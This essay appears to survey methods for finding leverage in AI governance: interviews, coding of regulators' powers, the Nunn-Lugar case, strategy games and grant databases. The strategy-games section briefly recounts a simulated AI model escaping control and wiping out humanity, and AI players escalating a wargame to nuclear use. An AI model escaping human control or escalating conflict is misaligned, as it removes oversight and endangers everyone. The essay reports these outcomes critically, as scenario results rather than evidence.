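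The authors started with a basic questionnaire for each of the four sectors and adapted it to each respondent's role. It took about 15 minutes and produced 53 answers per respondent. The questions covered 13 levers of power, a wider notion than in Maas's lists because it includes norms, labels and personal relationships. For example, the authors asked respondents whether they could go for a coffee or a walk with a superior able to make major changes.

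The answers appear as personas with invented names. Each persona portrays a single respondent, with the social and cultural details changed, and the quotations are real. The abstract mentions twelve personas, but the paper contains ten.

Some interview answers would be useful to an advocate and could not have come from a statute. A senator called Cameron relies on interest groups because there are too many issues to master alone, and asks each group who disagrees with it. If a group leaves out a major objection and Cameron later learns of it, the senator discounts that group's opinion. Advocates who choose their arguments by sector would have misjudged both an executive at a large technology company, who reported making some choices for the good of society, and an academic, who judged projects by their cost-effectiveness.

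The answers are less reliable on how much power the respondents have. Most felt able to change their organisations, but Cameron reported little influence over colleagues, and Alex, a policymaker at an AI research institute, reported minimal influence there. The authors had selected both for their power, so the two may have been modest or compared themselves with more powerful people, or the authors may have overestimated them.

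Almost all the respondents also said that stakeholders could contact them. One of these was Jaime, a civil servant in AI policy who declined to answer most questions for ethical, political and safety reasons. Mackenzie and colleagues doubt that the general public could reach most of these people in practice.

The authors offer five hypotheses for others to test:

- Formal methods of governing AI are falling behind, which gives informal methods more leverage.
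- Business marketing and the disengagement of communities dominate how institutions behave.
- Large technology companies deal strategically with both formal and informal power.
- Informal influence remains confined to elites and to separate circles.
- Collective action is growing quickly through large-scale initiatives.

Twelve questionnaires can suggest these ideas but not support them. The claims about formal methods and collective action describe change over time, so testing them would require comparable data from at least two dates. A researcher could, for instance, compare how often a private contact mattered more than the official consultation in government decisions from 2023 and from 2026. The claim about elites needs evidence from people outside those circles, whom the study excluded by selecting respondents for their power.

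### Power on paper and power in use

The European AI Office is a good example of how much the findings from documents and interviews can differ. In Schwab and colleagues' data, eleven jurisdictions have created a body to evaluate AI, and the AI Office is the strongest of these and the only one that can act on what it finds. It can demand information from developers, run its own evaluations and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Companies that break the rules face fines.

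Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded legal powers but not staff, budget or technical ability. Their coding would therefore be the same whether the office had five employees or five hundred. For what they left out, they cite other researchers. One considers the office under-resourced for its mandate and thinks that AI companies may end up leading the implementation of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Another, Anton Leicht, argues that enforcement against leading developers is politically fragile.

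Both are outside assessments. Officials could add how many of their colleagues can evaluate an advanced model, who has to approve a fine, and whether a superior has ever told them to leave a company alone. Their answers would need checking too, because officials might describe their office as overstretched to get a larger budget, or as ready to act if they are negotiating with a developer.

The choice of project depends on why an office is not using its powers. Seconding technical experts might help an office that is short of evaluators, but it would do little for one whose political leaders do not want a dispute with an American company. More legal powers would not help in either case.

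Japan shows the opposite pattern. It has no binding law on general-purpose AI, and its guideline on government purchases of generative AI is not legally enforceable. However, a Japanese expert told the researchers that recipients understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", because compliance affects who wins public contracts. AI guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates is also formally non-binding, but financial institutions that ignore it risk losing their licences. In Chile, the national consumer agency recommended more openness about the use of AI. Companies resisted at first, but one expert said that chatbots on commercial sites there now identify themselves as AI.

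Schwab and colleagues say their coding alone, without the interview, could not have revealed Japan's informal compulsion. But the accounts from Japan and Chile each come from only one person. Anyone can check the Chilean claim by visiting a few websites, whereas confirming the Japanese one would take interviews with several suppliers and officials.

Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, a study of North Carolina. They interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, five before and four after the state published an AI roadmap in July 2026, and coded 49 documents from 19 states. Council members described making decisions with limited knowledge, staff and time. The researchers had not started with a category for these limits, but once they heard about them, they could look for signs of them in all the documents. This was a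 sensible use of nine interviews, which are too few to show how common such limits are but can suggest what to look for.

Gaikwad and colleagues also coded duties on an agency separately from rights that a person can invoke, because a rule can impose a duty without creating a right. North Carolina, for example, instructs its agencies to notify people whom their AI systems may affect, but the same document states that it creates no enforceable right. If they had coded only whether the rules require notice, they would have marked North Carolina as covered and missed this limit.

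### Why a gap in the documents may not need a project

When few documents mention a risk, or no regulator has a particular power, another jurisdiction's law may already fill the gap, so a new project may not be needed. Switzerland, for example, has only one document in the twenty-jurisdiction study. An expert reviewer attributed this to Switzerland's reliance on the EU's AI Act, which has effects outside the EU.

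Some gaps are deliberate. India's guidelines attach no penalty to reports made to a planned national database of AI incidents, because the government wants people to report freely. A campaign to add penalties might reduce the number of reports.

Other gaps come from the limits of the research. Schwab and colleagues left out defence and national security because many of the relevant documents are unpublished, so their data cannot show whether a country lacks rules on military AI. They also did not count duties to report near misses.

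Someone may also already be filling the gap. When the study was written, South Korea was consulting on a draft notice that could partly close the gap in its incident reporting rules. North Carolina's roadmap lists who is responsible for adding the missing protections, with dates in 2026 and 2027. Document counts don't measure how many people are working on a problem, so they are weak evidence that it is neglected.

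Implementing existing rules may be more useful than writing new ones. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of 45 federal requirements on AI in the United States, in which reviewers could verify implementation from public records for fewer than 40 per cent. Some agencies may have complied without publishing the evidence, but a researcher coding the documents would have counted all 45 requirements as coverage, whether or not they were implemented.

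Even when a gap is real, the people in power may not want to fill it. Chile has no law in force requiring developers to test general-purpose models, but a bill that would require this has been before its legislature since 2024. A funder who knew only this might have paid for a better draft or a briefing for legislators. The two Chilean experts whom Schwab and colleagues consulted did not expect the bill to advance in its present form. One recalled that academics, companies and civil society groups had opposed the government's revised text at public hearings, and both said the administration that took office in March 2026 had not supported it.

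## Historical cases and strategy games: when leverage appears

The Chilean bill's prospects depended partly on which administration was in office. Lists of levers, surveys and document counts describe a field at one moment, so they are a poor guide to when an actor who has ignored a proposal for years might suddenly want it. To study timing, researchers either look back at earlier technologies, where the outcome is known, or run strategy games in which players act as governments and companies responding to an invented crisis.

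### The Nunn-Lugar Act, day by day

Muehlhauser opened his account of Open Philanthropy's grants with the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, which followed Carter's briefing to Senators Nunn and Lugar. The short version of the story omits that the preparation took a long time and the opportunity was brief.

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had the third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear arsenals in the world. The danger went beyond these weapons. The Soviet Union also had more than 600 metric tons of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. Over a million people worked at its nuclear facilities, many of them under severe financial pressure.

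American foundations had by then been funding work on Soviet weapons for years. Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, reviewed memoirs, histories and foundation documents to find out how much that work mattered. The Carnegie Corporation began a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War in 1983, partly to revive the study of international security (Carnegie Corporation, 2012). Between 1984 and 1989 the MacArthur Foundation made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, the last worth $5 million over five years. With this support, John Steinbruner at Brookings, Carter at Harvard and William Perry at Stanford developed the idea that the United States and the Soviet Union should secure and reduce their weapons together. The foundations also paid for dinners and seminars where scholars met members of Congress, so Carter and Perry already knew Nunn and Lugar.

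The opportunity came after a failed coup against the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, in August 1991. Nunn met Gorbachev in Moscow and came home convinced that the United States had to help keep the arsenal under control. He joined Les Aspin, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, in proposing a package of humanitarian aid, help with storing and dismantling weapons, and money to convert arms factories and house retired officers. The White House gave it little support, and opponents saw it as foreign aid. Nunn and Aspin withdrew it on 13 November.

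Meanwhile, four Soviet visitors had come to Washington to ask for help. One of them, the deputy minister of atomic energy, told a group of senators that his country lacked the facilities and money to store and dismantle its weapons safely. On 19 November David Hamburg, Carnegie's president, brought Carter, Perry and Steinbruner together with Nunn and Lugar. Carter presented the Harvard study, then stayed behind with three Senate aides to draft a bill. Two days later he repeated the briefing at a breakfast for 16 senators. Within about a week the Senate had voted 86 to 8 to spend $500 million of the Pentagon's money, and several senators who had opposed the first package voted for the second. President George H. W. Bush signed the bill on 12 December, 29 days after the first attempt collapsed and two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved.

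The law funded the transport, storage and destruction of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, with $400 million finally authorised, according to the MacArthur Foundation. In March 1992 Carnegie paid for the two senators, two of their colleagues and the experts to visit Russia and Ukraine. Congress then added money to convert factories, clean up the environment and house officers, all of which had been in the failed package. By 2013 the programme had eliminated 926 intercontinental missiles, besides the warheads. Perry, as secretary of defence, and Carter later helped run it from the Pentagon.

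### How much credit the foundations deserve

The two bills had similar aims and the same chief sponsor, but the first failed and the second passed. Several things changed between them, and two bills are too few to tell which change decided the vote. Carter's briefing took place, Lugar brought in Republican support, Soviet officials asked for help in person, and the new bill was narrower and presented as defence spending instead of aid. Some accounts nonetheless treat the bills as a kind of experiment on the briefing's effect.

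Accounts of what led to the Act also differ. Nunn recalled that Carter's report had "an astounding effect". Sara Kutchesfahani, who interviewed many of those involved for a doctoral thesis, gave the Soviet visitors more of the credit for creating a sense of crisis, and Lugar once suggested that warnings from Russian leaders had prompted the law. Scott Kohler, in a case study of the foundations' role, thought it a gross oversimplification to attribute the Act directly to their grants. The MacArthur Foundation, which has an interest in seeing its grants as effective, credits studies it supported with helping to generate the votes.

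Soskis concludes that Nunn might have got a similar law through without the report, but almost certainly not as quickly. If so, the foundations helped the law pass sooner, and the value of that depends on how likely someone would have been to steal or sell nuclear material during a delay. Carnegie Corporation (2010) records that some analysts think the danger was exaggerated. Elena Sokova, a Russian-born nonproliferation specialist, could hardly imagine the weapons designers selling their knowledge to rogue states. Her doubt is more about the scientists than the warheads, but it lowers the estimate of the harm a few months' delay would have done.

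The cost of the foundations' contribution is also uncertain. A briefing costs almost nothing, but the grants that trained the experts and introduced them to the senators ran for most of a decade, and Soskis left their total as a question for further research. A funder who counted only the cost of the report would greatly underestimate the cost of the whole effort. Keeping experts ready also requires continued funding, and the MacArthur Foundation itself later left the field, as Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* describes.

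### The Baruch Plan and the trouble with success stories

People write histories of briefings that led to laws but rarely of briefings that led to nothing, so a collection of well-known cases will make good preparation look more effective than it is.

The Baruch Plan is a well-documented failure. In June 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed to a new United Nations commission that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with uranium mines. The plan drew on a report by a panel that included Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Under the plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and destroyed first. It abstained when the commission voted that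 December, and because it had a veto in the Security Council, the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The planners of 1946 had first-rate technical advice, a detailed proposal and the backing of their own government, which is more than Carter had in 1991. But the plan needed the consent of a rival that was building a bomb and would have had to stop while the Americans still had theirs. In 1991 Congress could act alone, and the Soviet side was asking for help. Comparing the two cases, along with the failed package of November 1991, suggests some conditions that let prepared people act:

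- The analysis was nearly finished before the politicians needed it.
- The experts and the politicians had known each other for years.
- A sponsor could win votes on the other side.
- A bill was already moving through Congress, and the senators could attach their proposal to it.
- The owners of the dangerous technology wanted the help on offer.

Three cases are too few to prove that any of these is necessary. The list is most useful as a set of questions to ask about a proposed project, such as who would introduce the bill and whether its targets have any reason to cooperate.

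The last condition is probably the hardest to meet for AI. The Soviet weapons belonged to states that could no longer afford to look after them and could not easily rebuild a missile once it was cut up. Private companies own the leading AI models and earn billions from them, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them, so paying the owners to dismantle their products would make little sense. Muehlhauser used the Act only as an example of governance greatly reducing a risk from technology. He did not suggest that AI risks resemble stray warheads or that arms control for AI was urgent.

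AI also leaves experts less time to act. Nunn and Lugar had never seen Senate opinion change as abruptly as it did in those weeks of 1991, but the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models came one day after Amazon's warning. If decisions in Muehlhauser's "crunch time" come that quickly, experts will have no time to start a study or arrange introductions, so preparing early seems to be the lesson from the 1991 case that best applies to AI.

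### Intelligence Rising

No government has yet dealt with transformative AI, which is the main reason to simulate it in strategy games. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the United States, China and leading AI developers over several simulated years. Each turn, they choose policies and divide limited resources between making AI more capable and making it safer. A technology tree determines which advances become possible next, and a moderator announces the consequences.

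*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 simulation games over four years. Races between teams tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements, but these were fragile, and cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These findings rest on what the facilitators noticed. A log of every move would be better evidence, because facilitators who have watched dozens of games will remember the dramatic ones best.

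TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World* describes one game played in Paris by 12 people, including former officials and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. As human-level AI came within reach, no team was spending anything on safety. In the simulated year 2027, one team released a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe, and the model escaped control and wiped out humanity.

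The game's ending is very weak evidence about the real world. The organisers believe that extremely powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous, so they wrote rules under which players who neglect safety eventually face a catastrophe. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, hoped players would leave with a more visceral sense of how fast things can go wrong, which is a reasonable aim for a training exercise but is different from trying to find out what would happen. The players' spending is more informative, because the rules let them pay for safety and they chose not to.

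Governments have run similar exercises. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he began planning in the White House Situation Room for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials from several departments tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves and played them against each other. The details are classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the results influenced any decision.

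### The "Day After" exercises of 2025 and 2026

The largest recent series comes from RAND, an American research institute with a long history of wargaming. Its "Day After" games take about two hours, much less than a simulated race. Players usually act as the president's senior advisers. They receive news of a crisis, discuss what to recommend, and then get more news that makes things worse. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 games across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per game.

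*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked the government for support. Players had to judge whether either claim was believable, and they wanted a government able to make that judgement quickly. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive measures, even if these bypassed normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

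*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* summarises another six sessions, in which American spies are losing their access to Chinese networks because a new AI system is repairing the flaws they relied on. Cyberattacks then hit the American economy, and nobody is sure who is behind them. Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before it disappeared. Their leverage was about to expire, which pushed them towards acting before they knew who was responsible for the attacks.

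*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France that examined what happens after a government loses its leverage. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the first turn, ministers could put pressure on the developer. In the second, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and published its weights, so restricting FlowGPT no longer kept the ability from criminals.

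Even in the first turn, using the leverage was awkward. Ministers would have had to admit a failure of governance and act against a company in which the state had invested. They also had no independent way to assess the model and depended on what its developer chose to tell them. Participants spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. One of their suggestions was to use public funding and government contracts to obtain information from developers. Governments would have to do this before a crisis, while developers still want the money.

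### What a game can show

A game's results can depend heavily on the goals its designers give the players. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a small test of this with AI players. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, even after Red received extra nuclear weapons. When the designers instructed Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the conflict turned nuclear. The test included only a few runs of each version, and AI players may behave differently from people. But a human team told to win a race may also race mainly because it was told to.

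Comparing players under the same rules avoids part of this problem. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a much simpler game, in which two anonymous participants represent rival companies. In each round, they choose to develop their technology safely or unsafely. The game lasts at least five rounds and ten on average, and whoever has taken the most steps by the end achieves "technological supremacy". The instructions strongly encourage racing, so the overall amount of unsafe development reveals little about real companies. But both players read the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain why falling behind led to less safe choices. The disagreements in Two Moonshots are similarly useful because everyone had heard the same news.

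The number of runs matters as well. Suppose all six groups that played a scenario made the same choice. If the groups were independent, this would happen about once in 20 attempts even if groups made that choice only 61 per cent of the time. If all 43 groups in 43 games made the same choice, the equivalent figure would be 93 per cent, which is much stronger evidence. But the games, like survey respondents, are less independent than this assumes, because they share designers, facilitators and circles of players.

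The choice of players can also determine the recommendations. Most of these games begin with the government being taken by surprise, and the players are mostly officials, former officials and policy experts, so it is unsurprising that they ask for better intelligence, more technical staff and a written plan. The same requests recur in RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on 26 games about economic disruption, played between April 2025 and May 2026, but this repetition is weaker evidence than 26 separate studies would provide. Company executives who had to protect their revenue might have reached other conclusions. Funding is another reason for caution, because donors to RAND's series include Coefficient Giving, although RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

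In *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, Schwabe (1994) thought that games could increase understanding but could not solve a problem. Games are probably best at revealing decisions that planners forgot. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the wargame designer Yuna Wong recalls the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that, however imaginative they are, people cannot list the things that would never occur to them. An opponent or a crisis can force them to confront those things. Maas's lists, for example, include many ways to restrain a developer, but reading them would not have forced a minister to decide what to do about a developer the state had funded.

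Some of these neglected decisions have since come up in practice. Players of Two Moonshots worried in 2025 about how officials would check a company's technical claims, and the dispute over Fable 5 the following June centred on the same problem. An official who had played one of the games might have asked earlier who would judge the evidence if a company disputed it, although the games did not predict the order to withdraw the model.

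## Grant records: who pays for the work

Two decades after the Nunn-Lugar Act, Soskis still had no total for what foundations had spent preparing for it. People who map AI safety funding try to total similar spending as it happens. They want to know who pays for which work, so that donors can look for neglected projects and founders can see whom to ask for money.

A good current example is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund is a website where people publish project proposals and donors choose which to fund. It is also one of the 13 funders in the bulletin's table, so it knows the field first-hand but has a stake in what it describes.

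### How to build a funding map

The first step is to collect published grants. Manifund's Trace database draws on funders' own lists, the archived website of a bankrupt fund, and the tax returns that US nonprofits have to file. By November it listed $3.5 billion in grants from more than 800 funders.

The compiler then has to decide which grants count as AI safety. In Trace, an AI model does most of this sorting, and Manifund warns that its labels may be wrong. The bulletin uses a cruder rule and counts every grant from two Coefficient Giving funds. The fund for transformative AI granted $324.3m in 2025. The other granted $85m for global catastrophic risks in general, so some of its grants may have little to do with AI.

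Some funders publish no list of their grants, so even a public map of funding can depend on statements or guesses that readers cannot check. One such funder is the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pools donors' money for urgent projects. The bulletin forecasts that it will give $40m in 2026, based on private communications. Trace estimates $25m for the same year, and has itemised only 9 per cent of the fund's estimated giving to date.

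The last step is to remove double counting. If one fund gives $10m to another, which passes it on to projects, adding up both funds' grants gives $20m although the projects received only $10m. The bulletin still counts some money twice. For example, AISTOF made $1.75m of its 2025 grants through Manifund, so that money appears in both funders' rows. It is nearly a third of Manifund's figure but only about 0.3 per cent of the total for all funders.

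An earlier tally by an independent researcher, last updated in January 2025, handled this step more carefully. It subtracted Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund, a small fund that got about half its money from Open Philanthropy. It also left out grants that the FTX Future Fund made after 1 August 2022, because many recipients had to return the money when FTX went bankrupt.

The sums in that tally look small now. It cites estimates of about $9m for all spending on AI safety in 2017 and $40m from effective altruists in 2019. For 2023, it puts Open Philanthropy's spending at about $46m and that of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) at about $30m. It also estimates the cost of the safety teams inside four AI companies at $32m a year, with a plausible range of $19m to $54m, by multiplying their estimated size by typical salaries and doubling the result for overheads. The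 bulletin leaves out companies' in-house work, which must cost far more today.

The figures for Open Philanthropy's spending rise ninefold in two years, from $46m to the $409m that the bulletin gives for 2025. Much of that growth is real, but the earlier researcher counted only grants aimed at research on extreme risks, while Manifund counts two whole funds. Both also record a whole grant in the year it is awarded, so a large five-year grant can make a single year look exceptional.

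### The largest funders

The table lists the nine largest funders in the bulletin for 2026. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also funds animal welfare. Astralis pools money from donors in several countries. SFF distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and this year also from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Lightcone Commons started in July 2026 and runs shared funding rounds. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, funds academic research.

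| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Its budget for all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Estimate from $130m of grants it was finalising in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target in a job advert, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Its upper limit for all causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | Plan in a job advert |
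| SFF | $35m | $64m | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Its forecast for its first round |
| AISTOF | $15m | $40m | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Estimate |

With the four smaller funders included, the totals are about $566m for 2025 and $1.85bn for 2026, more than three times as much. Giving has clearly risen, but the size of the increase is doubtful because the 2025 total is mostly grants already made, while the 2026 total is mostly intended giving. SFF's 2026 figure is the firmest, but even SFF cut it by more than $1m within weeks of publishing it.

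Some of the intentions may not be plans to spend money this year. Astralis said in its advert that it would "mobilize" about $100m in 2026 and aimed to make $100m of grants in 2027. The wording suggests that Astralis hopes to raise a good part of the 2026 figure now and give it away later. Funders may also never give what they announce. The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once said it would give $20m a year to AI safety. Manifund found no sign that it had done so, and the statement is no longer on the fund's website.

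### How much depends on Coefficient Giving

Coefficient's share of the listed giving is about 72 per cent for 2025 (409 / 566) and about 54 per cent for 2026 (1,000 / 1,852). If the funders were firms in a market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would fall from about 5,400 to 3,300, which still counts as highly concentrated. The OpenAI Foundation and Longview account for more than half of the growth in giving by funders other than Coefficient.

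Both shares are rough estimates, and the second is much rougher. The billion dollars covers all catastrophic risks, which for Coefficient include pandemics. If only $700m of it went to AI, Coefficient's share would be 45 per cent. But the other funders' figures are also uncertain, and if they gave only half the amount forecast in the bulletin, Coefficient's share would be 70 per cent.

Double counting matters less. Lightcone Commons and three of the smaller funders (Manifund, the training organisation BlueDot Impact, and the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund) get some of their money from other funders in the table. These four account for $68m of the 2026 total. Even if all of it were counted twice, removing it would raise Coefficient's share only from 54 to 56 per cent.

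Missing grants are a bigger problem. Coefficient's public database showed $287m of 2026 grants from the two funds when Manifund checked in the autumn. It omitted an award of up to $160m to Resolution, a new nonprofit that studies how to align AI systems with human interests. Observer describes this award as Coefficient's largest ever for technical AI safety. The database also omitted more than $70m over two years for the research group Redwood Research and $10m for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is founding. These grants bring the total to about $527m, which leaves some $470m of the billion unexplained. Part of that is presumably for biosecurity, and part may be grants that Coefficient had not yet made or published.

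In August, a search of only the database for neglected topics would have missed the largest technical grant of the year. Totals for past years also change. Over two weeks in September, the 2025 total for Coefficient's fund for catastrophic risks fell from $97m to $85m, probably because staff changed the dates or categories of some grants. Any figure from such a database therefore needs the date the researcher looked it up.

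Smaller funders' records have similar gaps. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database lists 700 grants, but its payout chart shows 823, with a total value $4.9m higher. Some wealthy donors' gifts are very hard to trace. The foundation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife Lori reported $126m of grants in 2024. According to Observer, about $82m of that went to a donor-advised fund, an account from which donors recommend later gifts, and the fund's public filings do not show which charities eventually received the couple's money. Grant databases also omit donations to election campaigns, because these fall under separate disclosure rules.

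### Separating governance from technical work

The bulletin has no separate figure for governance. Coefficient has said that it committed $351m in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building, but the $58m left after subtracting this from $409m is not a reliable estimate of governance funding. The $351m is more than the database shows for the whole transformative AI fund, so the two figures cannot cover the same set of grants. Field-building may also include training for people who go into policy.

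Individual grants can be just as hard to divide. One older Open Philanthropy list puts every grant under the heading of potential risks from advanced AI. Five neighbouring entries add up to about $2.95m. Four of them paid for technical research or training. The fifth was $461,069 to Training for Good for its operating costs and a fellowship in EU technology policy. The entry doesn't show how much went to each, so governance received 16 per cent of the money if the whole grant counts, and less if some of the operating costs supported other programmes.

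In 2020 Muehlhauser avoided the problem by listing every grant that the foundation had made at least partly in the hope of affecting AI governance. This rule is sensible for someone who knows why the foundation made each grant, but outsiders usually don't. Counting mixed grants at full value also makes spending on governance look larger than it was.

Funders' descriptions of themselves help a little. AI governance is Macroscopic's only named AI programme, and several of the grantees that Astralis names work on law or governance. Schmidt Sciences mostly pays for technical research. But Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation, which account for two-thirds of the money expected in 2026, both fund a mixture. A careful researcher would give a range, with a low figure that counts only grants devoted entirely to governance and a high one that counts every grant that pays for any governance work. Anyone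 who publishes a single figure should explain how they treated the mixed grants.

Funders also label the same work differently. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,167,513 for the Safe AI Forum's work on AI policy, under the heading of risks from advanced AI. The Packard Foundation, a large American foundation that is not in Manifund's bulletin, also funds the Forum's International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from around the world. *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, a page in Packard's grants database, lists $300,000 in 2025 under special initiatives and $150,000 for 2026 under a heading about just societies, democracy, rights and governance. A researcher who searched only for AI safety programmes would find only the Open Philanthropy grant.

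### A map that starts from rights and society

A search that starts from democracy and human rights finds many more funders. The European AI & Society Fund pools money from foundations to support civil society groups that work on AI. For *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023), its staff surveyed the about 30 groups it then supported and looked up their funders. A researcher also interviewed 11 European foundations that were not yet partners, and spoke to a programme manager at the MacArthur Foundation about the situation in the United States.

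The groups named 41 philanthropic funders. They depended most on the Open Society Foundations (George Soros's network), Germany's Bosch foundation and Luminate, which the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up. None of the three appears in Manifund's bulletin. Several groups were worried because some of their main funders were reconsidering their strategies. The rights-and-society side of the field was also vulnerable to funders changing their minds, though it relied on about three large funders instead of one.

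It also had different gaps. The groups mainly asked for core funding over several years, which pays for salaries and rent and is not tied to a project. Without it, some could offer staff only short, insecure contracts. Groups working in Spain and Poland struggled to become known to foundations because they published mostly in their own languages. Others could not get an introduction to funders that accept applications only by invitation.

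The interviews with foundations suggest another obstacle that a list of grants could not show. Few of the foundations used the words "artificial intelligence" in their programmes. Most said they worked on democracy, and many staff and trustees thought AI too technical for them. One trustee became interested and helped pay for two conferences, but nobody on the foundation's staff had the expertise to take it further. Money for this work may therefore already exist inside democracy programmes, and a group looking for it might do better to persuade one programme manager than to search for a new donor.

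The survey's findings call for some caution because it was voluntary and covered only organisations that the Fund already supported. To save them work, the Fund let them describe their finances in any format, so the answers are hard to compare. The Fund also raises money for these groups, which gives it a reason to emphasise their needs. But it promised not to share their answers, even with its partner foundations. The groups feared that talking openly about money would hurt their chances of getting grants, so this promise probably made them franker than they would have been in public.

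The European AI & Society Fund has grown since then. In 2025 it supported 60 organisations in 27 countries, with 17 funding partners, according to its *Annual report 2025*. Its announcement *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* quotes staff of the Hewlett Foundation and an Omidyar initiative, neither of which is in Manifund's bulletin. The whole pledge is less than a tenth of what Coefficient may give to Resolution alone.

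A donor who relied on a single source might wrongly conclude that nobody pays for work on biased algorithms (from Manifund's bulletin) or that groups working on AI policy are always poor (from the European review). The review also warned against expecting steady growth. The MacArthur interviewee described a burst of American funding for AI and society around 2017 and another in 2020, after police killings and protests over racial justice, with hardly any new funders since.

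### Money from the companies and their staff

Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons all draw on money from Moskovitz, so counting them as separate funds makes the sources of money look more varied than they are. Most of Coefficient's money comes from him and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2026 he also supplied $29.03m of the $63.13m that SFF recommended in its main round, and about $5m for the first round of Lightcone Commons. Each has different people judging applications, so a project that Coefficient rejects could still get money from one of the others. But if Moskovitz lost interest in AI safety, all three would have less to give.

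Coefficient has also helped pay for some of the evidence about what to fund, including Rethink Priorities' survey and RAND's crisis games, and for some of the journalism. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* discloses that Coefficient is the publication's main funder. A reader who finds the same conclusion in a survey, a game and an article should check whether one donor paid for all three, though shared funding doesn't make the work wrong.

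Coefficient's financial and personal ties to AI companies are a separate worry. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, when it raised $124m. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz and Tuna's stake at about $500m in November 2025. Earlier that year they had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle to direct any large profit to philanthropy and, in Tuna's words, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Transformer notes that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

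In October 2026 Coefficient announced that it will immediately donate the shares from its future investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, according to the charity's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Coefficient expects to make more of these investments because some important safety work happens in businesses. By default, neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, will keep a financial interest in the companies. The stated aim is to keep Coefficient's AI policy work credibly independent.

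The rule removes the most obvious conflict, in which a funder of AI policy would grow richer if a law spared a company it partly owned. But it applies only to future investments, so the older Anthropic stake stays where it was, and the words "by default" allow exceptions. Coefficient could also still benefit indirectly from the companies' success. It has supported the malaria charity for 15 years, and if the shares turn out to be valuable, it might be able to give the charity less cash. That benefit would be much weaker than ownership, and Coefficient may well not reduce its giving.

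Donations from AI companies' founders and staff could soon matter more than any investment. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the pledged shares were worth $112bn at the IPO price, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. If the founders gave away 5 per cent of this each year and a third of it went to AI safety, they would add about $1.9bn a year, as much as the 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give in total in 2026.

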